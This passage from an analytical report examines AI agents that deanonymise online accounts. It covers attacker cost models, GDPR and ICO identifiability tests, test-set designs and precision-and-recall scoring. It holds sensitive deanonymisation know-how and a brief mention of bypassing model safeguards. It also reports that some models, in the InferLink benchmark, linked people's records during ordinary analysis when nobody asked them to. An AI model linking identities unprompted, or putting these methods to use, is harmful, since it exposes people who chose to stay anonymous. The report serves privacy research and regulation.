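An attacker may also have to build the agent, open accounts, buy data or learn how to get around a model's safeguards. If this one-time setup costs S and the attacker then tries N targets, it adds S/(rN) to the cost of each correct identification.

If the agent in the example costs $5,000 to set up, someone with a single target would pay that for a 30% chance of a correct name, or about $16,700 per correct identification. Hiring the investigator would be far cheaper. The agent becomes cheaper at 35 targets, and at 10,000 the set-up adds only $1.67 to each correct identification.

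A lone attacker's costs therefore depend heavily on whether someone else has already done the set-up work. Paleka and colleagues kept their agent's implementation private, and Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, prompts and tool settings. Withholding these details should hinder a novice with one target more than a state with thousands, but perhaps not by much. Lermen and colleagues used existing agents and did not have to train a model, so the real set-up cost may be well under $5,000. The cost per attacker falls further when members of a harassment forum share a tool that one of them built.

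The same distinction applies to defences. If an attacker can bypass a safeguard with a reusable method, the safeguard adds to S, which adds little to a mass attacker's cost per target. A defence that makes every attempt slower or less accurate changes a, r or f, so the cost it adds for a mass attacker grows with the number of targets.

### When a target becomes worth pursuing

If a correct name is worth V to the attacker, an attempt brings in rV on average and costs a + v(r + f). The attempt is profitable when V is greater than K. In the example, the newly exposed accounts are those whose names are worth between $37 and $525 to an attacker. Accounts whose names are worth more than $525 were already at risk, and attacking those below $37 still loses money.

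Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, used the same reasoning to explain why most internet users escape most attacks, calling cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". An attacker who wants money must gain more than they spend on average across all attempts, including the failures, and the spending includes the search for suitable victims.

This argument depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of victims. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam, and non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Herley classed most attacks that need knowledge of the victim as non-scalable, such as researching a user's old school to answer a security question. Identifying the owner of an account is also non-scalable.

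An agent lowers the cost per account, which in the example falls from $210 to $11 with checks included. Each account still needs its own search, so the total cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts. For 10,000 accounts, it would be $110,000 instead of $2.1 million. A company or a state could easily afford that, though each additional account would cost far more than sending another spam email.

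How many people this exposes depends on how value is spread among them. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that targeted attackers rely on value being concentrated in a few people, as wealth and fame are. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker after money can ignore the rest.

Distributions like this often follow a power law, in which the number of targets worth more than V is proportional to V^(−α). A 14-fold fall in K then multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 14^α, which is 14 if α is 1 and nearly 200 if α is 2. The value of α for anonymous accounts is unknown, so we can't convert a measured fall in cost directly into a number of new victims.

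Attackers often can't tell in advance which targets are valuable. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of worthwhile targets exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a success. If 1% of people are worthwhile targets, G has to be more than 99 times C.

In the example, this means dividing K by the share of accounts worth anything. Consider a blackmailer who believes that one forum member in a hundred would pay to stay anonymous, but doesn't know which one. Trying everybody by hand would be profitable only if that member paid more than $52,500. With the agent, about $3,700 would be enough. Ordinary people could probably raise the smaller sum, so a blackmailer might target a forum of ordinary people for the first time.

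Carlini and colleagues describe the same change as removing a choice attackers used to face, between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and putting very little into each of millions. They model the value of an attack simply as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Tailoring an attack to each victim raises the profit, but it used to take too much human labour to do widely. They argue that a model can do the tailoring, and that its mistakes matter little, because if 10% of attempts fail the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is true when a failure does the attacker little harm and is easy to notice. But in their own browser-extension test, almost two thirds of the reports were wrong, and identifying the wrong ones took manual analysis.

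These models describe criminals who want money, but V can also be the value a doxxer places on revenge. Someone with a serious grudge may value revenge at thousands of dollars and count their spare time as free. Cheap agents therefore matter more for people with a mild grudge or idle curiosity, who would otherwise have given up after an hour.

### The GDPR's "reasonably likely" test

Under European data protection law, whether someone is identifiable already depends partly on the cost of identifying them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. Recital 26, a passage that explains how to apply the rules, requires an assessment of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, based on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing.

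The UK kept this recital after leaving the European Union. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, concludes in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that the more feasible and cost-effective a method becomes, the more an organisation should treat it as reasonably likely to be used. A dataset can therefore become personal data without being altered, because the price of searching has fallen.

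The level of K matters under the law, whereas uplift is a ratio. An agent that cuts the cost from $52,500 to $3,700 has the same uplift as one that cuts it from $525 to $37, but only the second makes it likely that somebody will try to identify an ordinary person. No rule sets a dollar threshold. Researchers who want their results to be useful to regulators should report the ratio, both costs, and the hours of human work.

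The legal idea of identification also differs from the formula's. The ICO treats people as identifiable if someone can single them out from others, even without learning their names, so K leaves out some of what the law protects. But the ICO does not regard an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if it is right, because identification requires a degree of certainty. A long list of names from an imprecise agent may be only guesses, but if a $20 check can confirm the right ones, the list and the check together are a cheap means of identification.

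In September 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on who must have those means. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that the EU's Single Resolution Board had collected from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that had collapsed. The Board passed the comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the comments remained personal data for the Board but might not be for a recipient that had no key and no other realistic way to identify the writers.

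A cheap agent could provide a way to identify the commenters, since their comments, like the scientists' interviews, were prose. A recipient that once had no realistic means of identifying them may gain one for a few dollars per comment, and its legal duties would change accordingly.

Readers of the judgment disagree about when pseudonymised data are personal data. *When data relate to us*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, maintains that they still are, and that the test is what anyone could reasonably do with them. The blog's reading, that the answer depends on who holds the data, fits the Court's treatment of the recipient better. The difference matters less for data published on the open web, which anyone can access, including people with AI agents.

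The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would narrow the legal definition of personal data. EDRi objects that the new definition would depend on an organisation's technical ability to identify people. An organisation could then argue that data are anonymous in its hands because it has no investigators, but that argument becomes hard to sustain when the organisation can rent an agent for $3 an attempt.

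### The motivated intruder test

The ICO and the UK tribunal for information-rights appeals also use a practical test. The organisation imagines or hires a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data, and considers whether the intruder would be likely to succeed. The intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and uses investigative techniques such as questioning people who may know more. Examples of motivated intruders include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners.

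This intruder resembles the attacker in a well-designed uplift study, and both use ordinary tools. The ICO also tells organisations to consider what the intruder already knows about the person, whether the intruder is looking for someone specific or anyone they can identify, and how valuable the data would be to the intruder. If the data is valuable, organisations should assume a stronger intruder, who may have specialist skills or be willing to break the law.

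Cheap agents expand what a reasonably competent intruder can do, because an ordinary person with an agent can attempt work that used to require a specialist. The ICO already lists AI tools, such as generative AI chatbots, among the intruder's likely sources, so a motivated intruder test that leaves them out is incomplete. The ICO's guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so its wording may change.

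The number of records worth testing also changes. When each attempt took hours, a tester could reasonably focus on the few people someone might want to find. An attacker with an agent can try the whole dataset, so the tester should too, or at least a random sample of it. The ICO already warns against ignoring data that seem dull, such as supermarket records that reveal a customer's health condition. There may be no obvious motive for identifying that customer, but even a very weak motive would be enough at a cost of $37.

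Organisations also have to repeat the assessment as circumstances change. In another of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases the same kind of statistics about a programme for three years and refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a widely reported event has given people a reason to look for them, and more information about them is public. In the formula, the smaller candidate pool and the extra information raise r, and the publicity raises V. A fall in the cost of an attempt, a, could justify the same refusal even if nothing about the programme had changed.

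## Building a test set with known answers without exposing anyone

To score an identification, researchers need the ground truth, which is the account owner's identity, known independently of the agent. For an anonymous account, often only the owner knows it. If researchers run an agent on such accounts, they can't tell its correct answers from its confident mistakes, and each correct answer exposes someone who chose to be anonymous. Researchers have found six ways around these problems. Each affects who ends up in the test, and therefore how capable the agent looks.

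### Public profiles with the identifiers removed

Some people who write under a pseudonym also reveal who they are. Lermen and colleagues collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the direct identifiers. The agent then had to work out the user's name from what was left.

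The researchers removed an item if searching for it would lead straight to the profile's owner. They deleted personal websites, handles and code repositories, and replaced the name of a project the owner had founded with a general description. They kept employers, universities and hobbies. They also kept colleagues' names, because searching for one finds the colleague rather than the profile's owner. A stricter rule would have lowered the agent's recall, so the result depends partly on their choice of rule.

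The larger bias comes from which people are in the test set. Someone who links to their CV isn't hiding and probably writes about their work more freely than someone who fears their employer, and deleting the link doesn't change what they wrote. Recall also varied widely among people who had disclosed their identities. The agent correctly named 67% of the Hacker News users, but only 25% of 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs.

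Suppose an agent can name 60% of open users and 5% of careful ones. A test on open users alone gives a recall of 60%. If four in five real pseudonymous users are careful, the true recall is 16%.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figure may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. That is plausible, but precision can still fall if the agent names fewer people correctly. An agent that names 60% of people correctly and 7% wrongly has a precision of 90%, but if it names only 20% correctly and still 7% wrongly, its precision drops to 74%.

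Researchers can also use self-disclosed links in the other direction, to imitate a stalker who knows a person and wants to find their secret account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for their owners. Eight of the profiles belonged to people with more than one linked account, and the researchers found another four second accounts from evidence such as matching names and employers. They accepted any of a person's known accounts as correct. If they missed a second account, the test would count a correct match to it as an error.

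### One person's history split in two

Few users link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also made pairs by splitting individual users' Reddit histories in two. Both halves belong to the same person, so the correct match is certain, and finding it exposes nobody. The users don't need to have disclosed their identities, so the sample can include people who are careful to stay anonymous.

One dataset splits each person's Reddit history by community. It contains 9,781 people who discussed films in 2024 both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The attacker sees only their opinions of films. The researchers kept only users who had mentioned at least one film in both places, because nobody could match the others by taste in films. Excluding the others makes recall higher than it would be for all users.

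The other dataset splits each history by time, leaving a one-year gap so that the halves don't discuss the same news or the same house move. This imitates a person who abandons one account and later opens another. The attacker tries to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool containing their 5,000 later halves and 5,000 decoys. The researchers added another 5,000 earlier halves with no match in the pool, to measure how often an attacker names someone when it should abstain. That is hard to test on the open web, where researchers can't remove the right person from the search.

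Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone keeps apart on purpose. The time split also includes only people with at least three years of activity and 100 comments on each side of the gap, so it leaves out everyone who posts little. Both choices make recall too high. The gap makes recall too low for anyone who uses two accounts during the same month, since an attacker could then compare posts from both accounts about the same events.

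Split histories test only identity resolution. An attacker who links two pseudonymous accounts still has no name.

### Volunteers

Volunteers can consent to an investigation and check facts that were never public. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues had an agent investigate about 140 people, 89 of whom read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. For 20 volunteers, individual claims were also checked more closely, according to Antipov. That check matters because the average dossier was 12,800 words long, and a reader who gives it a single accuracy rating can miss a false sentence.

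More than a third of the people investigated did not complete the process. If most of them dropped out because their dossier upset them or because it was too poor to be worth reading, the ratings are biased in an unknown direction.

The agent found one volunteer's long-used anonymous account, but, as in *Profiling for Pennies*, it started from a known name rather than from the account.

To test whether an agent can identify an unknown author, researchers could ask volunteers to submit a pseudonymous account of theirs and then confirm or reject the name the agent returns. This is the only one of the six designs that can provide a certain answer for someone who is really hiding. But a whistleblower has little reason to give researchers a file that connects the account to a name, so the sample would contain too few people with a lot to lose.

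### Old data releases

Ko and colleagues reused the Netflix ratings and AOL search logs from 2006. For Netflix, they drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers. They took between two and eight ratings from a subscriber's record, changed about half of them by one star, shifted the dates by up to three weeks, and asked an agent to find the original record. They could check the agent's answer because they knew which record the ratings came from.

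This is a good way to compare an agent with the method it might replace. Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79% of the records and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53%, while the purpose-built algorithm found 56% to 60%, depending on its settings. But the original release was 480 times larger than this pool, and a forum history is much messier than a table of ratings.

The AOL logs have no answer key. Ko and colleagues used a language model to remove search histories in which users had revealed their identity, for example by searching for their own name. They then chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. An agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers confirmed ten of them against public evidence. Because the researchers picked these histories for being revealing, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. The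 age of the logs also distorts the result in both directions, since some pages that could have confirmed a match have disappeared and others have been added.

Old data can also harm people. AOL's users never agreed to be studied, and linking a name to a search history can reveal an illness or a debt even twenty years later.

### Invented records: InferLink

Invented people can't be harmed, and using them lets researchers change one condition at a time. Ko and colleagues used them to build a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten invented records, one identified and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both.

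Each record has nine features, five of which appear in both tables. Three of those five are broad, such as the type of product someone buys. The other two are rare, such as an unusual number of refunds, and narrow the match sharply. The remaining four features appear in only one table, and the analyst needs them for the ordinary business task.

The shared features provide one of three kinds of cue:

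- Intrinsic cues are personal traits and habits, such as refunds.
- Coordinate cues concern time and place, such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area.
- Hybrid cases mix the two.

The researchers also used each pair of tables with three different requests. In the implicit version, the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the first explicit version, the user asks the agent to find any customer who appears in both tables. In the second, the user gives a particular customer's number and asks for that customer's anonymous record. There are 20 pairs of tables for each kind of cue, so the 180 cases use only 60 different pairs.

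Before generating the tables, the researchers checked that a real analyst would plausibly need both, that neither was enough alone, and that they shared no direct identifier. They discarded scenarios that failed. The agents worked without web access. The researchers counted a case as a link if the agent identified the right person at any point in the conversation. A random guess would be right once in 100 tries, or once in 10 if the user had already specified the customer.

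These are the shares of cases in which each model made the link, without any added privacy instructions:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The first row is the most worrying because Claude 4.5 linked the person in 46 of 60 cases, even though nobody had asked for an identity. Most of the task could be done without linking, though an analyst who needs both tables will naturally try to join their rows. GPT-5 made the link in only eight cases and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing the task. Claude 4.5 scored 0.97, so linking may have helped a little.

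Refusals explain only part of the difference between models. GPT-5 refused a quarter of the requests to find a particular customer from coordinate cues. Its success rate on such requests was 65%, compared with 90% when the user named nobody. Ko and colleagues suspect that safety-trained models treat a named target combined with times and places as surveillance. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini seldom refused, and most of its failures came from missing the right cues or choosing the wrong record. Because a low score can come from either caution or lack of skill, testers have to record refusals separately.

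With 20 cases for each combination of cue and request, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The models also date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

InferLink leaves out most of an investigation. The agent receives ten tidy candidates without having to search for them, and none is nearly identical to the right person. A more realistic test would put invented people's posts, web pages and leaked records on a closed copy of the web. Lermen and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to make such data realistic. For instance, a person invented by a language model might mention every useful clue exactly once and never joke about living somewhere else.

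### Redacted data checked by hand

The redacted interviews that Lermen and colleagues used come from a set of 125 that Anthropic published, in which scientists describe how they use AI. The scientists are real people and someone tried to protect their identities, so the interviews resemble an actual target more closely than a public profile does. Lermen and colleagues accepted nine matches from 33 of the interviews. Ko and colleagues confirmed six matches from the same set, as the researcher Tianshi Li had in an earlier study.

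None of them published the names, so nobody can tell whether Li's six are the same people as Ko's. If Anthropic still knows who took part, it could score each team's list privately and return only the totals.

Ko and colleagues checked an answer another way. They gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. The agent named one person, whom the researchers could confirm was in the group. One success in such a small group shows that this kind of identification can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does.

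Hand-checking generally gives a count of confirmed matches but no recall figure, because nobody knows how many of the remaining people were identifiable. The count is biased towards people with public records, since a match is easier to confirm for a scientist with publications than for a shop assistant who may have nothing comparable online. The checker may also be persuaded by evidence that the agent selected, so it would be safer to give the checker several plausible candidates without revealing which one the agent chose.

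### Contamination

A model may name an account's owner from memory because its training data contained the account and the name together. This problem, called contamination, is a particular risk with self-disclosed profiles, because the page that gives researchers the correct answer may also have been in the training data.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but not on LinkedIn profiles. They have only indirect evidence that their results don't come from memory, which is that the models matched more people when they reasoned more. This is weak, because more reasoning could also help a model retrieve something it has memorised. The researchers add that memory makes the threat no smaller for the people concerned. That is true of accounts in the training data, but a test on such accounts will overstate the risk to someone who opened an account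 last month.

*Profiling for Pennies* distinguishes between the risk from what a model has memorised and the risk from searching for and combining public information. A test can separate them by running the same cases with and without web search. If an agent names 50 of 100 people with search and 15 without it, memory may explain those 15. Memory could also have contributed to some of the other 35, by suggesting a name that the agent then confirmed online.

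Researchers can therefore add other checks:

- They can compare accounts opened before and after the model's training data end, choosing accounts with similar numbers of posts, since new accounts usually reveal less.
- They can change a decisive fact, such as the author's profession. An agent that still returns the original name with the same confidence is probably relying on memory.
- They can include invented people, whom no model can have memorised.

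The live web causes a similar problem. A LinkedIn link removed from the test file is still on Hacker News, and an agent that finds the original profile can read the answer there. Researchers should block those pages where they can and search the agent's logs for visits to them. Otherwise, recall measured on self-disclosing users will be too high because the agent can identify them without using the clues in their posts.

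### Consent, other people and publication

A volunteer can't consent on behalf of a sister or a former partner. Antipov reports that the dossiers in Paleka's study included private facts about relatives, including one relative's psychiatric care. Mistakes can also add strangers' information to a dossier. The agent once mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the page of the volunteer's sister, and the same error with a person's page would have added an unrelated person's details.

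This problem also arises outside web searches. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 participants let a language model analyse photos, calendars and contacts on their phones. The model often also drew accurate, invasive conclusions about people in the participants' social circles. Researchers can reduce this harm by telling the agent to leave out other people and by filtering out details about them before anyone reads the results.

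Ethics boards reviewed all of these studies. Ko and colleagues had approval for "existing-data research", which describes the AOL logs but not the names the agent adds to them. A board should assess what a study will produce as well as what it collects. It should also ask in advance what the researchers will do if an agent uncovers someone in danger or names a person outside the study.

Lermen and colleagues withheld their datasets as well as their agent, reasoning that even profiles that are public today shouldn't become a permanent research file. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. As a compromise, outsiders could submit an agent to the researchers, who would run it on the private data and return only the scores. InferLink avoids the problem because its people are invented. Ko and colleagues have released its code but kept the evidence from their AOL cases secret.

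Names are hard to delete completely because an agent's search queries, downloaded pages and logs can all contain them, and the model's provider and the search service may keep copies. *Profiling for Pennies* found that AI search tools often continued to show profiles of people who had deleted the original posts. Before the first run, researchers should agree with their providers on how long data will be kept and set a date for deleting the logs. They should store the key that links accounts to names separately and delete it as soon as scoring ends.

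### Matching the design to the attacker

No single design covers every attacker, so the choice depends on what the attacker knows at the start and wants to find out.

| Design | Attacker question it can answer | Main bias or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public profiles with identifiers removed | Who runs this account? Or, in reverse, which account belongs to this person? | Recall too high, because the users weren't hiding |
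| Split histories | Do these two accounts have the same owner? | Recall usually too high, because the halves are alike; no name found |
| Consenting volunteers | What can I learn about this named person? If volunteers hand over an account, who runs it? | Few people with much to lose take part |
| Old released datasets | Can I identify people in a published dataset without building a special algorithm? | Dated records, and some have no answer key |
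| Synthetic records | Will the agent link these records for me, and does it depend on how I ask? | Small, tidy candidate pools and usually no search |
| Redacted data checked by hand | Can I identify anyone at all in this release? | Recall unknown; favours people with public records |

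## Scoring identifications: wrong names, abstentions and rare matches

Researchers who have a test set with known answers can score an agent by the share of people it names correctly, but this success rate doesn't distinguish wrong names from abstentions. Suppose two agents each name 60 of 100 people correctly. For the other 40, one agent returns no name and the other returns wrong names. Their success rates are equal, but the second agent has put up to 40 bystanders at risk, and the attacker still has to work out which 60 names are right.

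In the Netflix comparison by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 found far more records than Claude 4.5 when given two ratings. The researchers read the failed runs and found that Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, whereas GPT-5 used weaker clues to choose between them. Part of the gap may therefore come from Claude's caution, which the score did not reward because it did not penalise wrong names. Every subscriber in the test also had a record in the pool, so an agent never gained by returning no name.

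### Recall at a fixed precision

A better score is how many people the agent can name at a fixed precision. This requires the agent to attach a confidence level to each name. Researchers rank the names by confidence and accept as many as they can, from the top down, while keeping the share of wrong names within the limit. A precision of 90% allows one wrong name for every nine right ones, and 99% allows one for every 99.

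Suppose an agent examines 100 accounts whose owners could all be identified. Of the 40 names it gives with most confidence, 36 are right, so its recall is 36% at 90% precision. Of its top 80, 56 are right, so its recall is 56% at 70% precision. A study should report recall at several precision levels, because a professional with a demanding client would care about the first figure and a harasser who posts any plausible name would care about the second.

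Researchers know the correct identities when they choose the cut-off. An attacker doesn't, so they have to guess a cut-off or use one from another dataset, and may get lower precision than intended.

### What each stage adds

Lermen and colleagues used this measure in three closed-pool experiments, in which the system receives a fixed list of candidates and doesn't search the web. The system extracts identifying facts from each person's posts, searches for the candidates with the most similar facts, reasons about a shortlist to choose one, and calibrates its answer by estimating how likely the match is to be right. The search uses embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

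One experiment matched the 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Another matched the 5,000 Reddit histories, split by time, against 10,000 candidates. In both, every target had a match in the pool. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

| Method | LinkedIn, 90% precision | LinkedIn, 99% | Split histories, 90% | Split histories, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
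| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | – | – | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and calibration | 54.2% | 45.1% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The classical method adapts the Netflix algorithm. For LinkedIn, it compared 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of profiles. The algorithm is a weak baseline here because it was built for tables of ratings, and its near-zero scores don't measure how well a skilled person would have done.

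In the LinkedIn experiment, the researchers added reasoning and a new confidence score together, so the rise in recall from 4.4% to 45.1% at 99% precision reflects both better choices of candidate and better estimates of whether those choices were right. In the split-history experiment, which measured the two effects separately, reasoning added about four percentage points to recall at 99% precision and calibration added another 18. The LinkedIn results also suggest that confidence matters most when the attacker can tolerate few errors. Making the model reason harder left recall about the same at 90% precision but raised it from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99%.

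For calibration in the split-history test, a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible, until it had ranked them all. This requires a large batch of targets, so it would help a state or company but not a stalker looking for one person. It also doesn't always work. In the third experiment, on film discussions, ranking matches this way gave a recall of 0.7% at 99% precision, compared with about 3% for the confidence scores already assigned to the matches. The ranking used a weaker model, which may explain the difference.

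The film experiment was much harder overall. The system had only opinions of films to go on, and almost half of the 9,781 users had mentioned just one film both in the main forum and in the smaller ones. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, but it rose steeply with the number of films in common:

| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
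|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Users with at least five films in common made up 14% of the sample but about 45% of the people identified at 90% precision. The average recall of 8.5% therefore understates the risk for someone who posts a lot, and studies should break recall down by how much people have revealed.

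Recall at 99% precision is also fragile. In the LinkedIn test, a recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct accounts and only four wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can change the result. When Lermen and colleagues ran the system again to study the effect of pool size, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with the same 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision it was 55.2%, almost the same as before. The published margin of error for the first run, 42% to 48%, doesn't include 33% because it treats the cut-off as fixed. A safer summary is that the system found between a third and a half of the accounts at 99% precision.

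### When most targets have no match

All the results so far assume that the right answer is somewhere in the pool. Real attackers can't assume this, because the author of a forum post may have no LinkedIn profile. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Three rates then determine precision:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of targets with a match whom the attacker names correctly. This is the same as recall.
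- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker returns the wrong person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker returns any name at all.

Of N targets, πN have a match and (1 − π)N do not. The attacker returns πN × TPR correct names, and πN × FMR + (1 − π)N × FPIR wrong ones. Dividing the correct names by all the names removes N:

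Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Consider a system with a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02, which an attacker runs on 10,000 targets.

| Share with a match (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 250 | 100 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 180 | 68% |
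| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 198 | 20% |

The system's error rates are the same in every row. When only 1% of targets have a match, even a small chance of naming someone for each of the other 99% can produce far more wrong names than correct ones. A test in which every target has a match can't detect this problem because it doesn't measure FPIR.

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that their system keeps a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. The example holds the cut-off fixed, but an attacker who expects few matches can raise it and return only the names with the highest confidence. This lowers both recall and FPIR, and precision stays high if FPIR falls fast enough.

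If 100 of a million targets had a match, the system would name nine of them correctly. At 90% precision it could give only one wrong name, so it would have to return no name for almost all of the 999,900 people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people. One wrong name among them would correspond to about 200 wrong names per million, which would put precision at about 4%.

The 9% must therefore come from a cut-off at which the system named none of the 5,000. With an observed FPIR of zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out. Precision then no longer depends on how rare matches are, so recall levels off at 9% instead of continuing to fall. But zero errors in 5,000 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 5,000. At that rate, precision with one match per 10,000 targets would be 1.5%. The data support 90% precision at this recall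 only if at least about 6% of targets have a match. Showing 90% precision at one match per 10,000 would require testing about three million targets without a match and naming none of them.

Even if the precision held, the attacker would have to try about 111,000 targets for each correct name, which would cost about $1,100 at one cent per target.

### A field test with Google searches

The most direct evidence on rare matches comes from *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (November 2026), in which d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues tried to identify people in a sample of anonymised search data from six countries. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share such data with rival search engines. Alphabet paid for the study and checked the proposed matches, but didn't choose the attack methods.

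The team started with named people whom it could place in a particular region and week, mostly speakers and other participants at public events. It used language models to help look for short groups of searches that each person might have made. The data group at most three searches together, so the team had no long search histories like AOL's. Of 98,501 people, the team proposed a match for 1,972. Alphabet confirmed 93 and rejected 1,118. It couldn't confirm or reject the other 761, in some cases because the person searching hadn't signed in.

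Precision was 4.7% if all the unclear cases were wrong and 7.7% if they are left out. The team found searches by 0.094% of the 98,501 people it looked for. This share isn't recall, because nobody knows how many of those people had findable searches in the data. If every unclear match was right, the share would be 0.87%, about nine times as high. Studies should therefore report unclear cases separately and give results both with all of them counted as wrong and with all of them counted as right.

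The team dropped the final human review in its later attacks. It found a larger share of its targets (0.122% instead of 0.045%), but its precision fell from 11.3% to 5.2%. Both changes are what one would expect when an attacker stops discarding weak matches, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the targets and instructions also changed and the reviewed attacks produced only 16 correct matches.

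d'Entremont and colleagues put the cost at three hours of work, or about €105, per correct match. That excludes Alphabet's checks. If each check took 12 minutes, checking 1,972 proposals would add more than four hours per correct match. A real attacker would have no access to Alphabet's records and might be unable to check the matches at all.

### How far results extend to larger pools

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the LinkedIn test with random subsets of the Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, the full system's recall was 82% with 100 candidates, 68% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. Recall with search alone fell faster, from 74% to 27%.

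The researchers then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size. For the full system, fitted recall drops by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold, reaching 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A similar line for the split Reddit histories gives about 35% for a million. They call that estimate coarse and advise large margins of error.

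A straight line eventually predicts negative recall, so it can't be right indefinitely, and it can be badly wrong much earlier. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. A straight line through those points predicts 61% among 10,000, whereas their model predicts 21%.

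Their model describes the decline with two numbers: how much identifying information the technique has on average, and how unevenly that information is spread across people. If it is spread fairly evenly, recognition can stay nearly perfect up to a certain pool size and then collapse. If a sizeable minority of people are very distinctive, the decline is slow. A method that recognised authors by their writing style became much less effective above 100 to 1,000 people. The model predicts that one face-recognition system would be correct 62% of the time when identifying someone from a single photograph among everyone on Earth. Lermen and colleagues' system mainly uses what people write about, so the writing-style results don't apply directly to it.

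Rocher and colleagues tested their model on results from larger pools than those used to fit it. For techniques that work with noisy information, its typical error was 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger, 18 for one 100 times larger and 23 for one 1,000 times larger. The other curves they tried usually did worse. These errors are only a rough guide for the deanonymisation results, which report recall at 90% precision, because the tests scored techniques that always guess.

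A million candidates is about 11 times the largest LinkedIn pool, so the 45% estimate could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. The Reddit estimate extends the data a hundredfold and is much less certain. At 100 million candidates, an error of 23 points would be nearly as large as the estimate. The system would probably still find many people among a million candidates, but we can't tell from the data what would happen among 100 million. Every pool in these tests also included the right person. On a real site, the pool may be larger and matches rarer, and the researchers did not test that combination.

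### Counting the people wrongly named

The cost per correct identification leaves out the harm to people who are wrongly named, which can be severe. After a lawsuit in September 2026 accused seven men of a rape at Cornell University, online sleuths began looking for them. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes a man who had never attended the university but had the same first and last name as one of the accused. Strangers sent him abusive messages and threatened his friends and family. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) describes abuse of several people who shared a name with one of the accused.

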